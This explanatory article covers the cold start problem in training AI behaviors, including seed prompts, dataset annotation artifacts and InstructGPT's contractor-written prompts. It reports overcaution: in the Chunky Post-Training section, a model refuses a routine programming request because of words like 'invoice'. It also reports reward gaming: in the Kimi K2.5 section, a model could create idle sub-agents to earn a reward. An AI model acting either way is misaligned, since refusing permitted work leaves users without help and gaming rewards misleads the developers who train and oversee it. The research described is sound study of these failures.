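# The cold start problem in training new AI behaviors

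## Why some behaviors have no natural training prompts

The cold start problem in training AI models is the difficulty of teaching a model to do something that its users do not yet ask for. Developers train chatbots and AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) partly on example requests, known as prompts. The most realistic prompts come from usage logs, which record what people typed and what the model answered. The logs contain no requests for a new behavior, so during this cold start employees, contractors or another model must write the first prompts, known as seed prompts. The term "cold start" comes from recommender systems. *Exploiting Synergy Between Ontologies and Recommender Systems* explains that a new recommender system has no user ratings on which to base a recommendation.

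The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced a cold start with Kimi K2.5, a model from early 2026. It wanted the model to split large jobs among several helper models, or sub-agents, working at the same time. Old logs were a poor source of examples because most earlier agents worked one step at a time, and people with a big job have little reason to say how many helpers should share it. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes synthetic prompts built so that a model working alone would struggle to finish within its limits on reasoning steps and tool calls. Some required a wide search through many independent sources, and others required several lines of reasoning that come together only late. The team also included tasks inspired by real work, such as analyzing long documents and downloading files in bulk. The prompts did not tell the model to delegate, but the tasks went better if it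 did. On wide-search tasks, the finished system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. These gains came from the whole method, including the rewards, so they do not measure what the prompts contributed.

Some behaviors have no natural training prompts because they occur without a user request. *PASK* (2026) tests whether a model can notice when a user needs help but hasn't asked for it. The model sees a fragment of what the user said and a profile of the user, then decides whether to step in. On the cases that called for help, scores ranged from 18.8 out of 100 for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 83.3 for Gemini-3-Flash, and many models were good at either helping or staying silent, but not both. More logs of ordinary requests would do little to teach this skill, because the model has to act without a request.

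### Where prompts enter training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Nobody has to supply requests for this. The resulting model continues text, which is not the same as following a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives an example of the difference. Asked in French to write a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, the pretrained model GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments.

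Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example prompts paired with the wanted answers. Each example makes the model slightly more likely to give that answer to that prompt. SFT is where seed prompts are most directly needed, because a developer with no real requests has to create both the prompts and the answers.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts at a prompt, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. RL doesn't need written answers, but it still needs prompts, and it can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows occasionally. *Kimi K2.5* uses "cold-start problem" in this narrower sense, for pretrained models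 that don't use tools on images unprompted and so give RL nothing to reward. The usual remedy is a round of SFT first. For delegation, the obstacle was that the model could fall into the habit of working alone. Moonshot's team added a reward for creating sub-agents. They also rewarded subtasks that the sub-agents finished, because the model could otherwise earn the first reward by creating sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The team gradually reduced both rewards to zero during training.

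Pretraining and the later stages are no longer clearly separate. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) documents every stage of training an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. After the main pretraining run, the team trained the models on another 100 billion tokens of selected text, deliberately including instructions and worked-out reasoning to prepare them for SFT and RL. A model can therefore be trained on invented prompts well before the stage that outsiders associate with prompts.

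What the model learns depends on the prompt distribution, meaning how often each kind of request, wording and topic occurs in a set of prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reuse the Olmo 3 recipe, lists the contents of its SFT set. Of 2.1 million examples, 302,406, or about one in seven, come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Three sets of purpose-made mathematics problems supply about 220,000 more, and logic puzzles about 160,000. The developers chose these proportions to suit what they wanted to teach, not to reflect what people ask.

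### What can carry over, and where it lands

An imprint is a feature of the seed data, such as its style, topics or assumptions, that remains in the trained model or in its users' requests.

Two of InstructGPT's flaws may have come from its training data. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came from their instructions to contractors, which told them to reward humility about what one knows. If so, it came from how answers were graded, not from the prompts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise and offered several theories. They suspected that this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise, so the model had little training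 in spotting one. OpenAI did not test either explanation.

A comparison by the same researchers suggests that the topics of training prompts matter. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Such collections lean toward classification and question answering, which are easy to grade automatically but made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. On customers' prompts, the models trained on the academic tasks won fewer than 30% of comparisons against a model trained with SFT on OpenAI's own examples. The answers in the two kinds of data were also written differently, so topics are probably only part of the reason.

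An imprint on users is harder to establish. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users through about 140,000 conversations and found that most settle on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five sessions. Regular users who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in about 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for other regular users. An early style seems to persist, though a polite person may simply be polite throughout. The researchers tried to adjust for such differences statistically, and they make no causal claim. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because it found that differences between more and less active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot were present from the first conversation and looked "more inherent than learned".

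The topics users bring up also change with the model. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT new image-generation abilities in spring 2025, the share of messages asking for images rose sharply, and it stayed above its old level after the novelty wore off. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that the share spelling out the requested action fell by 14.9 percentage points. Šekrst and Karlić think users now assume the model will infer more, although a change in who was using ChatGPT could also explain the drop. All of these studies show that users have habits in how they make requests, or that their requests change along with the models. Tracing a habit to particular seed prompts would take a different kind of study.

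### Why usage logs cannot settle the matter

User logs underrepresent demand for behaviors the current model performs badly, because people stop asking for them or never start. A developer who trains a model on seed prompts, releases it, and retrains it on real users' requests can therefore still lack prompts for those behaviors.

A model's usage logs can be a misleading guide to what people want from it. Ouyang and colleagues note that the prompts people sent to GPT-3 were generally not in the style of instructions and were designed specifically for that model, which is why OpenAI had contractors write the first instructions for InstructGPT. A person who wanted a summary had good reason to write a text that GPT-3 would complete with one. Judging by the logs alone, hardly anybody wanted to tell a computer what to do in plain words, though this became the normal way to use a language model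 within a few years.

A toy model makes the feedback easier to see. It is an illustration made for this text and not a finding. Let d(x) be the latent demand for a request x, that is, how often people would make it if the model did everything equally well. Let q(x) be the share of x in the last training mix. Suppose that the demand the developer observes is proportional to

d(x) × q(x)^g

and that the developer uses the observed demand as the next training mix. The exponent g stands for how strongly people's willingness to ask depends on how much training the request received. If g is 0, the logs reveal latent demand at once and the seed prompts do not matter.

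If two requests are in equal demand, but the staff who write the seed prompts happen to write 90% of them for one and 10% for the other, the first request starts with nine times the share of the second. Each round of retraining raises that ratio to the power g.

| g | Seed mix | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90/10 | 75/25 | 63/37 | 57/43 |
| 1 | 90/10 | 90/10 | 90/10 | 90/10 |
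| 2 | 90/10 | about 99/1 | over 99.9/0.1 | practically 100/0 |

When g is 0.5, the effect of the accidental seed mix fades. When g is 1, the effect persists indefinitely, and the logs make it look as if the staff guessed right. When g is 2, the second request almost disappears after one round.

When demand is unequal, the logs can exaggerate the lead of the more popular request even if the seeds have no lasting effect. For example, if people want the first request twice as much as the second and g is 0.5, the mix settles at 80/20 whatever the seeds were, although true demand is 67/33. If g is 2 and the mix starts at 90/10, the neglected request can recover only if people want it more than nine times as much as the favored one. A request with no share in the training mix has zero observed demand in every round for any g above 0. This is the pure form of the cold start, and the request can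 enter the mix only if someone invents a prompt for it.

The value of g has to be measured, and it probably differs between requests. Some evidence suggests it is low. InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although over 96% of its training data was English and very little of it concerned code, so a model can handle a type of request well even when few of its training examples are of that type. Zhu and colleagues also found that users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 went back to trying new phrasings, so people do give models another chance. Developers also seldom copy the logs straight into the next training mix, as the logic puzzles in Olmo 3 illustrate.

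A formal result about a close relative of the toy model supports the other side. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies a service that loses the users it serves badly and then retrains on data from those who remain. In its model, a group's size in the next round is the number of members who stay plus a fixed number of newcomers, and fewer stay when the group's error rate is high. In a simulation, two groups began at equal size and the system worked equally well for both. Chance differences in accuracy drove away a few users from one group, retraining then favored the other, and after 500 rounds there was almost no data left from the first. A steady supply of newcomers, which the toy model lacks, did not prevent this. The decline does not always happen, however. An equal split is unstable if serving one group better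 harms the other enough, relative to how readily people leave.

Hashimoto and colleagues also took a step toward measuring the effect on people. They built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, varying the share written in African-American English from 10% to 90%. Crowd workers used the systems to retype tweets in either that dialect or standard American English, then said whether they would keep using such a system. From 1,000 responses, the researchers estimated how willingness to keep using a system depends on the training share. They simulated the later rounds because running them with live users would have cost too much. Paid workers' answers after retyping someone else's tweets are weak evidence of what real users would do. But researchers could use the same design for chatbots by training versions that differ only in how often one kind of request appears, then counting how many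 people come back with that kind of request.

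## What studies of dataset artifacts found, 2017 to 2022

Researchers who built language datasets in the 2010s faced an early form of the cold start problem. They wanted to train and test models on skills such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, but people seldom write such judgments down. So the researchers turned to crowdsourcing, paying many people through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to write examples. Workers read a short description of the task and a few sample answers before writing. A few hundred people could produce hundreds of thousands of examples this way.

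People asked to write examples for a dataset don't need the sentences themselves, and they tend to settle on whatever method gets the job done. This leaves annotation artifacts, which are patterns that come from how people wrote the dataset rather than from the task. Between 2017 and 2022, several studies measured how artifacts arise and what models learn from them. The studies used small models and mostly tasks with a fixed right answer, so they are only indirectly relevant to seed prompts for chatbots. But the researchers knew what the writers had been asked to do, which outsiders rarely know about a company's training data.

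### How the job changes the writing

The same people write differently when the assignment changes. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) showed this with the story cloze task, a test of common sense in which a model reads four sentences of a story and picks the right ending from two. Workers first wrote 49,255 five-sentence stories. Other workers then saw the first four sentences of some of these stories and wrote two new endings, one sensible and one wrong. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, and she tells him to grow up. In the sensible ending she gives him a second chance, and in the wrong one he is happy about the rejection.

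The task's creators had tried to rule out stylistic clues. The same writer wrote both endings in each pair, so personal style could not reveal the answer, and nine simple methods had scored roughly at chance. Schwartz and colleagues nevertheless trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to tell the endings apart by style alone, without seeing the story. It used sentence length, short runs of letters, and word sequences in which grammatical labels replaced the content words.

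Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier distinguished sensible endings from wrong ones with 64.5% accuracy. It distinguished original endings from new sensible ones with 68.5% accuracy, and original endings from wrong ones with 75.6%. When it had to choose between the two endings of a pair, as the task requires, it reached 72.4%, within 2.3 points of the best system of the time.

The original endings averaged 11 words, compared with 8.75 for the new sensible endings and 8.47 for the wrong ones. Wrong endings had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates", and exclamation marks were a sign of an original ending. Schwartz and colleagues suspected that each assignment puts the writer in a different state of mind, since deceptive writing shows some of the same features, but they did not test this. The 68.5% result is the most relevant to seed prompts because both groups of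 writers in that comparison were trying to write something sensible, and finishing someone else's story was still enough to change the style. An employee who makes up a user's request is likewise doing a different task from a user who needs something done.

Better instructions may reduce the problem. Writers for COPA, another test of common sense, had instructions to be as brief as possible and to avoid proper names and slang. The style classifier reached only 53.2% on COPA, close to chance, though this may be partly because COPA has only 1,000 examples.

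### Shortcuts that give the answer away

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction), given that another sentence, the premise, is true. To build SNLI, the best-known dataset for this task, researchers showed workers the caption of a photo and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis was that there are at least three people on a loading dock. The possibly true one was that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the false one was that she is not taking money for any of the sticks.

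Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis without the premise, which should be impossible. They used fastText, a simple program that uses single words and pairs of neighboring words. They also tested it on MultiNLI, a similar dataset covering many genres of text, and compared it with always choosing the most common label.

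| Test set | Always the most common label | Classifier that sees only the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

To find the clues, they measured how strongly each word went with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

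The fraction inside the logarithm is 1 if the word is equally common under every label. With three equally frequent labels, the fraction is 3 if the word occurs under only one label. The researchers added 100 to every count so that very rare words would not dominate the results.

The top words suggest a few strategies. For contradictions, workers negated something, with words such as "nobody" and "no", or said that people were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity in a photo. For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or a cause, like the woman's family in the loading dock example, or a detail such as "tall" or "sad". For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" and "guitar" with "instrument". Some deleted words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral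 and contradictory hypotheses. No single word was very frequent, which suggests that workers used many shortcuts.

The researchers who designed the task may have introduced some of these shortcuts. SNLI's guidelines gave the workers a sample premise about two dogs running through a field, with a sample entailment that mentioned animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailments in the finished dataset. Gururangan and colleagues thought it likely that the sample had primed the workers, but they had no comparison group of workers who hadn't seen it.

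Models given both the premise and the hypothesis also seemed to rely on the shortcuts. The researchers split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples, 72.7% on the hard ones, and 86.5% overall. Deleting the easy examples from the training set could create new shortcuts. If every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the remaining uses of "no" would be mostly in entailment and neutral examples, and the word would become a clue for those labels instead.

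Whether a shortcut helps or hurts a model depends on the data it is tested on. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained hypothesis-only models on one dataset and tested them on others, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on SNLI scored 0.85 on SNLI and about 0.63 on MultiNLI. It also scored 0.63 on SICK, where people had only labeled ready-made sentence pairs. On JOCI, another dataset of that kind, it scored 0.51. A model trained on MultiNLI scored 0.46 on JOCI, so MultiNLI's clues were slightly misleading there.

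Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy. They gave each training example the weight

w = 1 / P(label | hypothesis)

where P is the estimated probability of the correct label given the hypothesis alone. An example with a 90% giveaway gets a weight of about 1.1, and one whose hypothesis points the wrong way, with a probability of 10%, gets a weight of 10. In practice they softened the formula, because small errors in a tiny probability produce huge changes in the weight. At one setting, the accuracy of a full model trained on MultiNLI rose from 41.2% to 48.6% on JOCI, but fell from 76.2% to 66.7% on MultiNLI itself. Part of that fall is probably the share of the old score that came from shortcuts. A developer who tests a model only on data from the same writers would see the remedy as a loss.

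### The same tests on newer models

Language models now write much of the data that crowd workers used to write. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and used each model to write about 134,000 training examples. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was 86% to 96% on the model-written datasets and 72% on the human-written one. The model-written text was more repetitive than the human-written text. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict a premise. In any of the model-written datasets, ten words were enough to label over 60% of the examples correctly.

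Some of the clues in the model-written data matched words in the instructions. In Llama-2's data, "someone" and "catch" indicated a neutral sentence, and both words appear in the prompt's example of one. Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left out the filtering that most developers apply to synthetic data, and their three models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about a carefully filtered dataset from a current model. But they show that replacing crowd workers with a model does not by itself remove artifacts.

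Artifacts are not inevitable, though. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures and tests it with two models, each with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Given both the premise and the hypothesis, the models achieved F1 scores of 77% to 88% (F1 counts both missed cases and false alarms). Given only the hypothesis, they scored 21% to 29%, below the 33% expected from guessing. But a model that gives the same label whenever the premise is missing can also score below 33%, so a classifier trained on SEA-NLI's own hypotheses, like the one Gururangan and colleagues used, would be a stricter test.

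A strong model can also succeed without the full question through legitimate reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the answer choices of multiple-choice tests without the questions. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Their written reasoning included some crude shortcuts, such as picking the only choice that does not belong in a kitchen. More often, the models used knowledge that the test was meant to measure, or worked out what the question probably was. When a model tried to guess an ARC question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if its final answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong.

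The written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer, and some of the test questions may have been in the training data. Still, a high score on partial input no longer proves that a dataset is flawed. This objection barely applies to the 2018 result, because a program that only counts words and word pairs cannot reconstruct a missing premise.

### How much depends on who writes

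Individual writers' habits also affect a dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined annotator bias, in which a model learns the habits of particular writers along with the task, or instead of it. They used three datasets with records of who wrote each example. MultiNLI had 402,517 examples from 380 people. CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, had 11,096 examples from 132 people. OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, had 5,457 examples from 84 people, one of whom wrote 24% of them.

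Adding the writer's ID to every example when training BERT raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. An ID contains no information about science, so it can help only if writers differ in ways that are connected to the right answers.

A model can often recognize the writer from the text, so it may not need the ID. When Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify the writer of an example, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1 for the five most prolific writers of CommonsenseQA, and 0.80 for the top writer of OpenBookQA. On MultiNLI it scored below 0.5.

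The researchers next tested whether a model could handle writers it had never seen. For each dataset, they chose five groups of five minor contributors. They trained BERT on everyone else's examples, tested it on the group's, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by between 12 and 23 percentage points. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, with falls of up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MultiNLI, and gains for some groups. The 23-point figure comes from a group that wrote only 0.8% of OpenBookQA, or about 44 questions, and it varied considerably between runs, so the fall across all five groups is stronger evidence than the size of any one fall.

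Accuracy might fall on new writers' questions because those questions are harder. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out the work of one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of it into the training set while keeping that set's size constant. If the questions were just hard, a few examples should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five writers, so the model had been missing something about how they write. On MultiNLI, accuracy barely changed. Geva and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is less affected because of its size and because the work is spread more evenly among its writers. They ran this check only on the prolific writers, so it does not show how much of the 23-point fall was due to difficulty.

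A small team writing seed prompts for a new behavior resembles OpenBookQA's writers more than MultiNLI's. The closest recent parallel is *Beyond Demographics* (2025), though it studies people who rate texts rather than write them. It reports that large language models trained to predict individual people's ratings did not generalize well to people absent from the training data, and that information about those people's social background barely improved the predictions.

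### What writers copy from their instructions

The instructions, which researchers usually write themselves, are another source of artifacts. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) used the term instruction bias for patterns that workers copy from the examples in their instructions. They collected the instructions for 14 datasets, most of them for question answering, identified the most common word pattern among the sample questions in each, and searched the finished datasets for the same pattern. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the sample questions and 60.5% of the items that workers wrote.

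Quoref tests whether a model can work out whom or what a phrase refers to. About 36% of the 11 sample questions shown to its workers asked for a name, in wordings such as "What is the name of". The workers amplified this pattern, which appeared in 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions. In the part of the MC-TACO dataset that covers the duration of events, all three sample questions began with "how long", as did 87.6% of the test questions, although the task allows other wordings, such as "What is the duration of".

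These averages probably overstate the copying in some datasets. In four of them, the shared pattern is "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", and many English questions start that way whatever the instructions contain. Parmar and colleagues respond that datasets for similar tasks have different patterns, each matching its own instructions.

They also ran a small experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions for the MC-TACO and Quoref tasks, using instructions with and without sample questions. With samples, 68% of the MC-TACO questions used "how long", compared with 38% without them. The share of Quoref questions asking for a name was 32% with samples and 8% without. For MC-TACO, the students used 4 distinct patterns with samples and 10 without. This is the study's most direct evidence that examples cause the copying, although it comes from only ten people. "How long"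 is also a fairly natural way to ask about duration, since more than a third of the MC-TACO questions written without samples used it.

As a remedy, Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of varied examples. Showing more examples of the same kind would not necessarily help, because the datasets in which workers amplified the pattern tended to have relatively many examples already.

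### Whether larger models are less sensitive

To study how instruction bias affects models, Parmar and colleagues trained some models only on items with the pattern, then tested them on items with and without it. The average relative drop in score on items without the pattern was 24.5% for the base models and 8.3% for the large ones, so they concluded that larger models are less sensitive to such patterns.

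The two averages do not cover the same datasets. The average for base models includes DROP, a dataset of number questions on which the gap was 58%, but the researchers tested no large model on it. Without DROP, the base models' average gap is about 16%. The researchers also tested a second model family, BART, in which size made less difference. The table compares the six datasets on which both sizes were tested, so the T5 figures for the base model are recalculated without DROP.

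| Model family | Training data | Gap, smaller model | Gap, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Only items with the pattern | 16% | 8% |
| T5 | Full training set | 10% | 3% |
| BART | Only items with the pattern | 28% | 22% |
| BART | Full training set | 10.5% | 10.4% |

The larger T5 model did clearly better on average, but not on every dataset. With it, the gap shrank by about half on Quoref and vanished on ROPES, where only 42 test items had the pattern, but grew slightly on two other datasets. For BART, adding training items without the pattern helped far more than using a larger model. The models were also very small by current standards, with 220 million parameters in the smaller T5 and 770 million in the larger.

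Later experiments with larger models give no clear answer. For *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues planted misleading patterns in training data for Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one dataset, correct answers contained an irrelevant date and incorrect ones did not. The team trained 162 versions, using SFT and two methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers, with the pattern affecting either 10% or 90% of the examples. A higher share of misleading examples often lowered accuracy, but in some mathematics tests accuracy held steady or rose slightly. The larger models seemed somewhat more robust, but the team called this result inconclusive.

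*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that making a model larger did not stop it from relying on sentence patterns. The study fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 statements of fact in which each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in, always came in its own sentence pattern. A model with 1 billion parameters completed 93% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern but only 42% in a pattern borrowed from another kind of fact, and a model with 13 billion completed 94% and 40%. Replacing key words with their opposites hardly changed the models' answers as long as the sentence pattern stayed the same. Filling the pattern with random words did change them, so the models were not ignoring the words entirely. Instruction training, which these models had already gone through, did not prevent the problem either.

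Such a perfect match between topic and sentence pattern is rarer in real training data, so Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from the FLAN collection. When they used synonyms in the wording, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets was 69% with familiar templates and 36% with unfamiliar ones. They call this result speculative because they don't know whether GPT-4o was trained on FLAN. They also counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, so some of the difference comes from how they sorted the templates.

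### From labels to kinds of answer

In chat training data, the nearest equivalent of a label like "contradiction" is the kind of answer paired with a prompt, such as code, a refusal or a correction. Developers assemble SFT data from many separate sets, each made for one purpose. If the people who wrote the coding prompts happened to use formal language, a model could learn to respond to formal prompts with code.

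Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, looked for such mistakes in models current in late 2025. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. GPT-5.1 responded with a Python program to a few lines of everyday advice, such as going for a walk if it is sunny. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request because the names in the code included words such as "voucher" and "invoice".

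They found these cases with an automated search. One model writes prompts that combine up to five features, such as a topic or a way of restricting the answer, and a second model scores how badly the tested model responds. Features that appear in high-scoring prompts are more likely to appear in the next round. In the search for unwarranted refusals, all or nearly all of the 75 resulting prompts produced one in most of the models, but the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1%. Unnecessary mathematics was rare in nearly every model. Because the search selects for failures, these percentages do not indicate how often ordinary users encounter them. When the researchers reworded the prompts and reran them many times, the average failure rate was generally still in the tens of percent, so the failures were not flukes.

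An odd habit in a chat model can come from pretraining rather than SFT data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists study in people. Models with the same pretraining had similar biases even after training on different instruction datasets, so the instruction data had much less influence than pretraining. Nobody outside the companies can check which training stage is responsible in the closed models that Murray and colleagues tested.

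Tülu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a better test because its developers released all of its post-training data. Murray and colleagues traced many of its failures to specific patterns in the SFT examples, then removed or changed data to test whether those patterns were the cause. The correlations appeared in the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions, although the smallest overfitted to them most consistently. They also persisted through the later stages of training, including RL.

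## The prompts that started instruction following, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best documented example of a cold start. The company wanted a model that follows instructions, but people who used GPT-3 rarely wrote instructions. Ouyang and colleagues describe how contractors wrote the first prompts and how customers' prompts later became the main source, and they give counts for each stage of training.

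### How people prompted GPT-3

GPT-3 users learned to write the beginning of a document in which the answer would come next. In 2020, people could apply for access to OpenAI's API, which let their programs send text to GPT-3. They could also type prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out the models.

Twilio's *The Ultimate Guide to OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020), by Miguel Grinberg, is a tutorial on this technique. Grinberg wanted GPT-3 to produce more placeholder names like "foo", which programmers use in sample code. Typing "foo" and starting a new line did not work, but typing "var: foo" on one line and "var:" on the next did, because the second line was visibly unfinished. To get simple explanations, Grinberg wrote one worked example, with the label "thing:" before the thing and "eli5:" (explain like I'm 5) before the explanation. After that, he only had to type "thing:"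 and something new to get an explanation of it.

Some prompts told a short story. Andrew Mayne, who demonstrated GPT-3 to reporters and politicians for OpenAI, collected several in *GPT Demo Set List*. To simplify an encyclopedia article about Jupiter, he wrote that a second grader had asked what the passage meant, pasted in the article, and added a line introducing a plain-language version. GPT-3 then wrote that version, because it was what such a text would contain next.

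Prompting this way took skill and did not always work. *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022) reports on a talk by Long Ouyang, one of the researchers. Ouyang said that getting the original models to work reliably enough for a commercial product took a surprising amount of effort and was sometimes impossible. When OpenAI was about to launch the API, a member of his team suggested developing an easier way to use the models.

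### The prompts contractors invented

OpenAI needed instructions to train on, and it asked its contractors for three kinds: plain, few-shot and user-based prompts.

For plain prompts, contractors made up any tasks they liked, as long as the tasks were varied. Ouyang and colleagues print five contractor-written prompts but don't say which kind each one is. One asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini, another for a sentence containing the word "serendipity", and a third for answers to three questions about a news article on the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

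For a few-shot prompt, a contractor wrote an instruction and several pairs of inputs and answers. The instruction might be to give the sentiment of a tweet, with each pair consisting of a tweet and the word "Positive" or "Negative". The researchers turned K pairs into K training examples, each using one pair as the test and the other K − 1 as worked examples. Five labeled tweets therefore produced five training prompts, each containing the instruction, four labeled tweets and one unlabeled tweet. The correct answer to each prompt was a single word.

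User-based prompts started from applications for API access, in which people said what they hoped to use the API for. To keep applicants anonymous, one contractor read a list of applications and turned them into vague, general tasks, leaving out anything specific to one applicant. Other contractors then wrote prompts to fit those tasks.

The applications were a clever source because, unlike usage logs, they described what people wanted before learning what GPT-3 did badly. But an application describes a use rather than making a request, so the contractors still supplied the wording and the details. The waitlist was also tilted toward the networks of OpenAI's employees, who had supplied its first names. The researchers do not report how many prompts of each kind they collected, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the seed data had any connection to real demand.

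About 40 contractors worked on the project. OpenAI hired them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, which supplies workers to produce training data. They invented prompts, wrote the example answers for SFT, and ranked the models' outputs. To get the job, they had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, and write good answers to delicate prompts. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

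The researchers kept the group of contractors small so they could work closely with it, and answered questions in a shared chat room. With so few writers, individual habits could have noticeably affected the data, as they did in OpenBookQA. Instruction bias, where contractors copy patterns from the examples they are given, is also possible. Readers cannot check for it because the paper reproduces the instructions for rating answers but not those for writing prompts.

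OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT had merely learned these contractors' tastes. A separate group who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's about as often as the original contractors did. This test measured how people judge answers, so it does not show whether the invented prompts affected the model.

### From the first model to customers' prompts

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on the contractors' prompts and answers, using only SFT. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company released this model as a test version on the API in January 2021. Customers could now give instructions to a model trained to follow them, and OpenAI collected their prompts to train the next one. A year later, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on the API.

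OpenAI used only prompts from the Playground, where it warned users, each time they switched to an InstructGPT model, that it might train on their prompts. It left out requests from customers' finished products because consent for those was harder to get. The researchers then removed prompts that began with the same long stretch of text, took at most about 200 from any one customer, and filtered out personal information. They also told the contractors to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear.

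The finished InstructGPT was trained in three stages: SFT, training a reward model to predict which answers the contractors prefer, and RL using that model's scores. The contractors wrote a smaller share of the prompts at each successive stage.

| Stage | Contractors' prompts | Customers' prompts | Contractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 89% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 20% |
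| RL | 0 | 31,144 | 0% |

The SFT figure is so high partly because the researchers made many training prompts out of each few-shot instruction. If few-shot prompts were common, the 11,295 prompts contain far fewer separate ideas. RL needs no written answers, so the researchers could easily use customers' prompts in bulk. The RL prompts averaged about six per customer, so they came from roughly 5,200 customers.

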